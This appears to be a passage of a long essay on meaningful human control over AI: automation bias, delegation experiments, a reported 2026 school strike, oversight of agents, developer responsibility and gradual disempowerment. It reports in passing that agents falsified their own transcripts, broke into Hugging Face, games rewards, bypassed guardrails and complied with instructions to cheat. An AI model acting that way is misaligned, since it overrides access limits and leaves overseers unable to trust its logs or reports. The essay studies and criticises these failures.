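The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, based an account on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of guidance control. They argue that a person's presence is not enough for control, because an operator may be able to influence only the less important parts of a process, or may know too little to do more than press a button when a light comes on. They set two conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

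Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For Nozick, a person knows something only if they would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. For the triage tool, this becomes:

- if a patient needed a doctor at once, the tool would rate her urgent
- if she did not, the tool would not rate her urgent

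A system can seem to pass this test while responding to the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. The triage tool relies on chest pain in a similar way. Chest pain usually accompanies a heart attack, so the mistake shows only in patients who have one without the other.

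No system responds perfectly, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be, and for whom. A hospital that looked only at the triage tool's low overall miss rate might conclude that the tool met the condition, even though it does far worse on patients with atypical symptoms. Someone also has to decide whose reasons count. If the managers care most about short queues, the tool may serve that aim very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends. Their example is a commander who seeks an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war.

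Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat tracing as a requirement on how a system is designed and run, which people can meet before anything goes wrong. At least one person involved must be in a position to understand what the system can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The term has a slightly different sense in discussions of blame, where tracing means following a harm back to an earlier choice.

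Suppose nobody told the nurse about the tool's 40 per cent miss rate for patients with atypical symptoms. She knows that the family and the hospital will hold her responsible for sending the woman home, but she does not understand the tool. The firm's engineers know the miss rate, but they assume clinical staff will catch the misses, and it does not occur to them that anyone might hold them responsible for a death in an emergency department. Nobody then meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same situation in an army, where programmers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, and commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon.

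They call this a responsibility gap, but the term can mislead, because the engineers may well deserve blame for not passing the figure on. The hospital lacks someone who is both able and motivated to prevent the death in time. It could fix this by telling the nurse about the figure and training her to act on it. The firm could help by holding its engineers accountable for how hospitals use the tool.

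Airline pilots normally defer to collision-avoidance systems, which steer modern aircraft out of danger in a split second. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a pilot has a duty to check before the flight that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. The nurse would likewise have a duty to ask about the tool's limits, and the firm would have a duty to give her an answer she can use. But unlike a pilot, who can refuse to fly an unsafe aircraft, a nurse can seldom refuse to use software that her employer has bought.

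The tracing condition is also easy to satisfy on paper, since it requires only one suitable person. An engineer in another city might know the figure and accept full responsibility while nurses kept sending the same kind of patient home. The tracking condition would still fail, so this would not qualify as control under the theory. A hospital could nevertheless name that engineer in its documents as evidence of oversight and do nothing more.

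The theory does not require a person to approve each decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with critics of autonomous weapons who think a person must decide on every attack shortly before it happens. They think a commander could keep control from further away by using a weapon only where it behaves as intended, though they doubt that current military training and procedures are good enough for this. Which form of oversight gives people control is therefore partly an empirical question.

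### Whether people catch an AI system's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence points the other way. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested classification that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced also fell, from about 82 per cent to about 46 per cent.

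These were specialists looking at the evidence themselves, so a hurried nurse may well do no better. Suppose she catches one in five of the tool's misses. Among patients with atypical symptoms, the miss rate would fall from 40 per cent to

40 × (1 − 1/5) = 32 per cent.

If the nurse caught half of the tool's errors, the figure would fall to 20. A rule that sends all such patients to a doctor would remove the tool's errors for this group however tired the nurse was, but it would give doctors more work.

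AI advice may continue to affect people's decisions after they stop receiving it. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, cites experiments by Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute in which participants classified medical-themed images with help from a biased AI system and kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. Participants in such studies are usually not clinicians, and someone with years of practice might be harder to mislead. But a nurse who learned her job alongside a triage tool may have picked up its blind spot about nausea, in which case she is not an independent check on it.

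Other research concerns the sense of agency, a person's feeling that they are causing something to happen. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes two studies of what leads drivers to take back control of a self-driving car. In the first, people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough of their surroundings to take over in an emergency. Respondents generally accepted responsibility for the car, but the strength of their sense of agency did not significantly affect whether they intended to take over if something went wrong.

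The article suggests that many users may feel encouraged to avoid the responsibility to intervene. This interpretation goes somewhat beyond the finding, because a driver can lose track of the road without wanting to avoid responsibility, and what people intend may differ from what they do when driving at speed. But the result fits the nurse's position, because people can sincerely accept responsibility for a system and still be unable to correct it.

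Governments have relied heavily on this kind of oversight. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions based solely on an algorithm, others stress that officials may depart from its advice, and others require meaningful human input. Green finds two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies also make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm. In Hindi (2025), in *Green*, he adds that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule, which is a practical reason for the first flaw.

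Susienka gives an example of how oversight can erode. COMPAS is a program that predicts whether defendants in the United States will reoffend. Its makers did not intend courts to rely on it alone, but Susienka writes that in practice they frequently have. (The company that owns COMPAS disputes many of the criticisms of it.)

Green's evidence dates from before 2022, when government algorithms mostly produced scores without written reasons. A written explanation might help an official spot an error, or it might make a wrong answer more persuasive. Human checking is worthwhile even when it is unreliable, since a nurse who catches one in five of a tool's misses still saves some patients. The danger is that a hospital will buy a weak tool because it assumes she will catch nearly all of them. To address this, Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that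 its planned form of human oversight works, and then submit both to democratic public review before adopting the system.

### How delegation changes what people ask for

People can also lose control of a decision through how they instruct the system, before it has done anything. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which each participant saw ten die rolls on a screen and was paid for the numbers they reported, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so the most anyone could gain by lying was 25 cents.

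Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program do it. Those using the program instructed it by writing a rule for each roll, choosing example reports for it to learn from, or setting a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In the first study, with 597 participants, those assigned to a program had to use it. In the second, with 801, participants could choose whether to use one, and about half did. The table gives the approximate share who were fully honest, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

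| How participants reported the rolls | Delegation compulsory | Delegation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% (90–98) | 95% (93–99) |
| By writing rules | 75% (67–81) | 75% (67–84) |
| By choosing examples | 50% (43–60) | 50% (37–58) |
| By setting a goal | 15% (8–19) | 15% (10–25) |

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating easier because people can get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. Participants who wrote rules had to tell the program to report a 6 when the die showed a 1 in order to cheat, while those who used the dial only had to turn it towards profit.

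The lowest figure calls for some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. People choosing at random would have scored about 14 per cent, and anyone who left the dial near the middle without much thought counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers measured how far the reports exceeded the real rolls, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The dial's design may therefore affect the size of the effect, but probably not its direction.

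Hospitals often set goals such as shorter waiting times. In older software, someone would have had to write a rule that nausea without chest pain is not urgent, and a colleague might have objected to it. A manager who asks for an AI tool that shortens waiting times does not have to consider such a rule, even if the tool ends up following something like it.

A further study had 390 participants write instructions in ordinary language for a person and for a language model. Participants described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent, but many of the human agents refused, even though refusing lost them money.

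Köbis and colleagues repeated this with a tax game in which participants declared their earnings and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. People asked machines to cheat slightly more than human agents, wanting them to declare 82.9 per cent of income on average, against 85.0 per cent for human agents. Across the two games, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, while machines carried out about 60 per cent in the tax game and 95 per cent in the die game. The most effective remedy was to end the user's message with an explicit ban on that form of cheating, which is hard to do in a hospital, where nobody can list every wrong in advance.

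Companies have since replaced all four models, so these compliance rates can't predict what a model would do in late 2026. The finding about people should stay valid for longer. A human subordinate who refuses an order acts as a check on the person giving it, and an organisation that replaces subordinates with software loses that check unless the software also refuses.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved better when they delegated decisions in a game where a group must contribute enough money together to avoid a likely loss for everyone. It also cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. The effect of delegation seems to depend on what people delegate and on who would notice bad behavior.

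These games cannot show how often a hospital manager would give an instruction that endangers patients. The players were anonymous and had only cents at stake, with no licence to lose and no patient in front of them. Professional duty might make real managers more careful, but budgets and targets might make them less so. Participants also had nothing to do after giving an instruction, so the experiments do not test whether people would correct a system after seeing its output. Köbis and colleagues also note that they did not study teams, collusion or differences between cultures.

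### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the Iranian town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 175, and at least 123 of the dead were children. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

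Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026), Dario Amodei said that a human still makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike. He was therefore describing how the process is meant to work and could not say what happened that morning.

The Pentagon has not made public most of what it knows about the strike on a school in Iran. In March, Turse (2026) wrote in *Pentagon Report* that the military had found that a US missile hit the school because of a "targeting error". An investigation that began that month included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon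 release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress had called for the findings to be released. Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said that the investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering a standard intelligence review. The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

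The claim that AI contributed to the strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September. According to Erfan's (2026) summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officials involved in an unreleased internal review pointed to flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline goes further than the summary, since AI is one of four factors and the Pentagon has published no such conclusion. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports Palantir's position that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

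A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but we cannot infer from this how long anyone spent on the school, because many teams may have worked at once and some may have chosen their targets weeks before. Old intelligence could also have led to the same strike without any AI. If the strike would not have happened without the AI system, the reason may be that the system replaced analysts who would have asked how old the intelligence was.

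If the officials' account is right, however, a human approval would have given little protection. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) illustrate tracking with a military system that should report children at a target if and only if children are there. A system that draws on outdated images cannot do that, and an officer who sees only its output cannot correct for the failure. Like the nurse, the officer would be responsible for the decision without knowing the fact that mattered most. Somebody could then be asked to justify the staffing cuts, which were an earlier human decision, but outsiders cannot tell who approved the strike, or on what information, until the findings are public.

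### Overseeing agents in advance

Case-by-case approval becomes harder still with AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps without asking. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, answering messages, arranging meetings and declining requests dozens of times an hour. At 40 messages an hour around the clock, the agent would handle 960 a day. Reviewing each for half a minute would take the research leader eight hours, so delegating them might save her little time.

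Spot checks of single messages would not be enough either, because reasonable actions can add up to a bad pattern. The agent might have a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a slot already taken, yet turn away mostly students because their requests tend to come at short notice. Or it might send an unpublished manuscript to one plausible colleague after another until half a dozen people have it. The research leader would object to both results, but she would not notice either from a single message.

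Baum and colleagues conclude that she has to exercise much of her control before the agent starts. She writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it where the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a matter back to her. She might forbid it to send out manuscripts, tell it that students come before journalists, and have it ask her before it declines the same student twice. Baum and colleagues stress that these instructions are only a statement of intent unless some mechanism enforces them. Training can make the agent inclined to follow them, and software barriers can stop it from breaking some of them. After the agent has run, she inspects the record and revises the instructions.

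In terms of meaningful human control, this is a way to make an agent track a person's long-term plans and commitments as well as her immediate wishes. It also helps locate responsibility. The research leader may have forgotten to mention students, the software may have represented her instruction wrongly, the agent may have ignored it, or she may never have read the record. In each case, Baum and colleagues hold her answerable for the result, even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions. That seems fair for someone who chose to use the agent and wrote its instructions, but it would be much less fair to an assistant who had inherited both.

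The inspection stage has the same weakness as other oversight, since a person who cannot read 960 messages a day cannot read 960 log entries either. But she can review counts, such as a weekly table of declined meetings grouped by who requested them. That table would reveal the problem with students in a minute, if she had thought to list students separately. The log also has to be accurate. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts during the July 2026 incident, so the log should be kept where the agent cannot alter it.

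Learning from each round works well when the early mistakes are declined meetings, which the user can rearrange with an apology, but badly when the first mistake is a death. Baum and colleagues present their approach as an addition to monitoring and intervention. An agent that can do irreversible harm must be instructed from the first day to stop and ask a person before any action that could cause such harm. That person needs the time and knowledge that approvers often lack, but has far fewer decisions to make.

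### Whether grave decisions need a person to bear their weight

All of this assumes that oversight is meant to prevent mistakes. Susienka, a philosopher, argues that something would be lost even if an AI system always reached the same conclusion as human experts. Her argument concerns grave decisions within an existing relationship, such as a judge's sentence or a doctor's choice of treatment. The person whose life is at stake has a claim to what Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply as a person. For Susienka, this requires someone who understands what the decision means for that person's life, makes the decision their own and communicates it, which she calls bearing the moral weight. A judge who only reads out a sentence chosen by a program does not bear that weight, even if the program is accurate.

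Susienka thinks that people who hand grave decisions to AI also lose occasions to question their own laws. A judge who has to apply a law to a particular defendant may come to doubt the law itself, and a society that regularly faces such cases keeps asking whether its punishments are right. A current language model can also argue that a law is unjust, but citizens who left that questioning to a model would no longer be governing themselves. She therefore supports a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases and wants the public to deliberate about which ones.

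The obvious reply is that a worse human decision also wrongs people. In the earlier example, where nurses working alone miss twice as many emergencies as the tool, insisting on unaided human judgement would send about 100 more patients a year home with an unrecognised emergency. Knowing that a person had borne the weight of the decision would hardly console their families. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people who have suffered biased treatment may prefer an AI judge, but she thinks we should be honest about the loss.

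The reply is strongest where there is a fact to get right. Whether a woman is having a heart attack does not depend on who decides, and a doctor who took her seriously would want the most reliable evidence available, including the tool's prediction. Susienka objects that statistical predictions treat people as members of a kind, and that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". This is too strong, because a doctor who worries about a nauseous patient is also relying on what happened to earlier patients. The reply is weaker for prison sentences, because a judge must partly decide what the defendant deserves, and no later test can show that a program got this right more often than she did.

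In medicine, the two demands can often be met together. A doctor can use the rating as evidence, examine the patient, make a decision and explain it to her. Susienka doubts that adding a person with the power to override the system is enough, because the pressure to agree with it is strong, and she cites Karen Yeung's warning that such people may become moral crumple zones. Her doubt is justified if the doctor has two minutes and needs a manager's permission to disagree, but it is much weaker if the doctor has time to examine the patient and knows where the tool tends to fail. If a hospital employs fewer doctors because the tool is accurate, those who remain have less time to examine patients.

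## Whether developers still choose what they build

Hospital staff can oversee only the tool their employer buys. Developers decided much earlier how that tool would work, but they too can argue that they had little real choice. They can say that the system's traits emerged from training, that a rival would have built it anyway, or that AI now does much of the building.

### Traits that nobody designed

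The argument from emergence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers are responsible only for the traits they chose to give a system.
2. A trained model's traits emerge from its training, without anyone choosing them.
3. So developers are not responsible for those traits.

Much of the second premise is true. No engineer in the triage case wrote an instruction to disregard nausea. A model can also gain abilities just by being made larger, and developers still cannot identify most of its traits by examining its internals. But people can be responsible for a result they shaped without specifying it, just as a grower who chooses the seed and where to plant it is responsible for the crop.

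AI developers make similar choices:

| Decision | What developers choose | In the triage case, the firm could |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What to include, filter out or add | Look for records that cover women's symptoms properly |
| Objective | What training rewards and penalises | Penalise a missed heart attack more than a false alarm |
| Tests | Which failures to look for, and in which groups | Count misses separately for patients without chest pain |
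| Release | When to release, to whom and with what warnings | Tell hospitals about the 40 per cent miss rate |
| Withdrawal | Whether to correct, restrict or recall a system | Suspend the tool after the woman's death |

Developers can also choose the cause of a trait without wanting the trait. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more capable models become better at gaming these rewards, and may bypass safety guardrails if cheating raises their score. This tendency is now well known, so a firm that keeps using rewards a model can game has accepted a risk of more cheating.

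Cost makes the developer's position harder than the grower's. A grower can try again next year, but a firm that finds a bad trait in its model after months of expensive training will be tempted to patch it and carry on. The firm still has a choice then, though it had better options before the run began, when it could have planned a smaller trial or budgeted for a second attempt.

### The start button

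In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) bases human responsibility on the choice of whether to start, which people keep however unpredictable a system becomes. He imagines a factory whose robots build cars on their own once someone presses a start button. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute from other parts, and the finished car differs from the blueprint. The person at the button neither foresaw nor controlled this. Calderonio still denies that the robots decided anything, because they were executing a program that allowed them to adapt, and they could not have refused to start, whereas a person can stay in bed when an alarm goes off.

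Calderonio applies this to Sparrow's killer robots. Like those who trace blame to the decision to deploy a weapon, he holds that the officer can be blamed, because pressing the button was the last human decision that contributed to the death. He accepts that this narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't entirely close it.

His conclusion does not depend on the disputed claim that AI systems are not agents. If a man sends a violent friend to collect a debt, we blame him for the beating even though the friend is an agent. A more serious weakness is that the argument singles out the last person to start the system. In the triage case that might be the nurse, who opened the patient's record because her employer required it. AI agents can also start other agents, so the last time a person started one may have been weeks earlier, for a different task.

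The idea works better for developers, who start training runs and releases knowing much more than the nurse does. A company can also halt a training run or recall a product, whereas the robots in the imagined factory cannot stop until they finish the car or fail. The company is therefore responsible for letting a system continue as well as for starting it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

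### Whether a rival would build it anyway

A developer may admit that it has a choice but say that the choice makes no difference. If it declines to build a dangerous system, the argument goes, a rival will build the same one, so the world will be no safer, and no one has a duty to make a sacrifice that achieves nothing.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every bowl. Each bandit can say he harmed no one, because nobody notices the loss of one bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that a person who contributes an imperceptible part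 of a harm is responsible for that fraction of it.

The bandits each add a little to the harm, whereas a developer with a rival claims to add nothing. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a closer case, in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Parfit holds that both gunmen acted wrongly even though neither made a difference, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. The people who do the harm together are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. Two laboratories that release equally dangerous models in the same week would form such a group.

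If only one laboratory releases its model, the excuse is weaker still, because the rival has done nothing yet. The claim that it would have acted is a prediction, and it is seldom certain. Suppose that a firm's release carries a 10 per cent risk of a serious accident, and that if it held back, there would be an 80 per cent chance of a rival releasing a model just as risky. The risk would then be

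0.8 × 10 = 8 per cent.

By holding back, the firm would lower the risk by two percentage points, which is a lot if the accident would kill thousands of people. But if the rival were more careless and its model carried a 15 per cent risk, the figure would be

0.8 × 15 = 12 per cent,

and holding back would make things worse. This is the best case for a careful company that stays in the race. If its figures are honest and no better option is open to it, it may deserve little or no blame for releasing the model. Unfortunately, the firm itself estimates how careless its rivals are, and it profits from a high estimate.

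If a joint limit made every firm hold back, none of them would cause the accident. The more certain a firm is that others would replace it, the less it can achieve alone and the more it needs an agreement that binds them all. So even if the excuse that others would replace it reduces a firm's blame for continuing, it strengthens the firm's duty to seek joint limits. Every firm that makes this excuse has the same reason to negotiate.

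Some companies have publicly accepted part of this duty. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that OpenAI also wants an international body that could slow AI development. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down. These calls have some value, but they commit a company to little until it backs a specific rule that would bind it. OpenAI's own pause in training also shows that it was still able to stop despite competition.

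### When AI does much of the building

The argument from automation is that people no longer choose what gets built, because whoever does the work makes the choices and AI now does most of the work of building AI. The first premise is false of most organisations. An architect, for example, chooses what a building will be like without laying any bricks. Assessing the second premise requires figures, and the leading companies published many in the autumn of 2026.

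Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, though some components were becoming automated. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

On 29 November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor in its recent progress, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile fully. They may describe different periods, or AI may have helped the company keep up its pace as the problems got harder. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is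 Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu also said people would keep overseeing the process.

OpenAI's figures suggest more delegation. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Kahn reports that by mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If the two kinds of workday were equivalent, agents would be doing about three quarters of the work. But their performance is uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running models.

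METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other laboratories' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

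Agents do worse when they have to come up with the idea themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to discover a training method as good as one in a recent research paper they had not seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gains.

So people still make the largest decisions. OpenAI says that its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. DeepMind's 88 per cent is weaker evidence, because a person can "steer" a code change with close attention or with a single click, just as a nurse can approve a rating either way. The difference matters more as work speeds up. Suppose a researcher used to spend six hours coding an experiment and two hours deciding what to test and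 reading the results. If agents do the coding, she can direct four experiments in an eight-hour day and still give each one two hours of thought, but if her manager expects sixteen, each gets half an hour.

People could later lose these decisions too. OpenAI aims to have, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions, and Kahn quotes the company's admission that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. If OpenAI went ahead without knowing how, an engineer in 2029 might truthfully say that she could not control what the system built. But her excuse would not cover the executives who had approved the programme years earlier, while they could still stop it, and responsibility would trace back to them.

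### Withholding a model, and warning about it

Some of those closest to these decisions doubt that their companies are making them well. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, said that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix the problem, while others want to stop training new models. Staff have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

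The sources are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many employees hold each view. But people do not debate stopping unless they think stopping is possible. The choice belongs mainly to executives, and employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety. An employee whose objection is overruled has much less control over the outcome than the person who overruled her, though she can still refuse to do the work.

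Keeping a model internal also leaves some of its risks in place. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in, and a company can use a model it has withheld to help build the next one. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

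Company leaders have voiced similar fears in public. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's unfair business practices laws and cites the leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

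An executive who publicly warns of a danger cannot later plead ignorance, because the warning is good evidence that they knew of it. But a rival who saw the same evidence and kept quiet knew just as much, and one who avoided looking should have known, so neither is less blameworthy than the executive who spoke. If courts or the public treated only those who gave warnings as guilty, executives would learn to say nothing, and everyone else would lose information they need.

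A warning can fulfill part of a duty. In Sparrow's example, an army that is told about a weapon's flaws can decline to use it. People who are told that AI might threaten humanity cannot decline, so hearing the warning does not mean they have accepted the risk. A company leader who gives this warning still owes them an explanation of why the company continues. "Our rivals would be worse" is a possible answer, if the company has evidence for it and is also working for joint limits. A leader who warns of catastrophe and changes nothing either does not believe the warning or has decided to take the risk on other people's behalf.

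### Losing influence without a single bad decision

Even careful developers might together produce a world that nobody chose. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. This dependence gives institutions a reason to serve human interests, in addition to laws and elections. As AI replaces human labour and thought, institutions depend less on people and that reason weakens.

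Losses of human influence in one area could speed up losses in another. Firms that earn their money with few workers could spend it on lobbying for rules that favour automation, while AI systems produce more of the news and entertainment that shape what voters want. A government that got most of its revenue from automated firms would have less need to please its citizens. Each step might look sensible to the person taking it, even if the steps together cause serious harm. Kulveit and colleagues think the eventual loss could be irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe.

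Smaller losses of agency are already familiar. *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, scholars convened by the Vatican, describes travellers stuck in loops with an airline's chatbot and people who can no longer find their way without an app. These problems do not show that the larger loss will follow, since a traveller can still complain or change airlines.

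One objection is that if AI systems do what their owners want, the owners can ask them to forecast a loss of human influence and help prevent it. That would help only if the owners could also act together. A firm whose AI correctly predicts this loss may still automate because its competitors will. Another objection is that people can keep power without being economically useful, as pensioners do in many democracies. But pensioners have working relatives who share their interests, and today's workers will become pensioners themselves. No country has tested whether its institutions would protect a population that hardly anyone needed.

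The theory is also hard to disprove, because it predicts a slow change through many causes and assumes that institutions will fail to adapt. They have adapted before, as when industrial workers won votes and labour laws. But those workers could strike, and a strike is only a threat if employers need the workers. The risk therefore seems plausible, but the theory seems a weak basis for predicting what will happen. Developers also should not use it as another excuse, since some of the steps are large and visible. A company that sets a date for automating its own research has made a decision that its executives can defend or reverse.

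### A slower pace and the cost of delay

In paragraph 106 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo calls for a slower pace of development. Recent releases show how pace affects people's ability to choose. Google released four Gemini 4 models in 36 days, between 13 October and 18 November 2026. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If outside reviewers took that long to examine the first Gemini 4 model, Google would have released all four before they finished. A public debate or a new law takes longer still.

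But delay also harms people. In the hospitals where nurses would miss 200 emergencies a year without a triage tool and 100 with it, six more months of testing would mean that about 50 more patients go home with an unrecognised emergency. If the testing allows the firm to halve the remaining misses, the improved tool will prevent another 50 a year and offset the harm from the delay after one year of use. If the testing finds nothing, those 50 emergencies will have been missed because of a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary.

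The firm might avoid much of this trade-off by releasing the tool with a rule that sends nauseous patients straight to a doctor. Similarly, developers could slow the training of the most powerful models without holding up a triage tool built on an existing one. Slower training could still delay treatments that stronger models would help researchers find, and nobody knows how many people would die as a result. But developers can withdraw a faulty triage tool, whereas they might never regain control of a very capable system once they lost it. That difference justifies a longer delay for frontier models than for the triage tool, but it doesn't determine how much longer, and the people who would benefit from a cure have as much claim to a say as those who fear the risk.

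## What to do when no one is at fault

Longer testing catches more faults, but some patients will still die because of errors that no reasonable test would have revealed. Suppose that everyone in the triage case took due care. The data company's records covered women's symptoms properly. The firm counted its tool's misses separately for each group and told the hospital, which trained its nurses on the tool's weak points. But the woman takes two medicines that almost nobody takes together, and they alter her symptoms in a way no doctor has described. The tool rates her as non-urgent. The nurse examines her and feels uneasy, but she knows that the tool has usually been right when they disagreed. She sends the woman home, where the woman dies of a heart attack.

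Nobody deserves blame for this death. Some philosophers think people should simply accept this. Others think someone should volunteer to answer for the death, or that people owe the family something because of their connection with the tool.

### Accepting the gap

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks why a responsibility gap would be bad. A common worry is that people who cannot be blamed have less reason to be careful. He replies that gaps arise only where people did take due care. An engineer who releases a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate its risks is negligent, even if she could not have predicted exactly what it would do. Others may still blame her, make her pay or punish her, so she has just as much reason to be careful.

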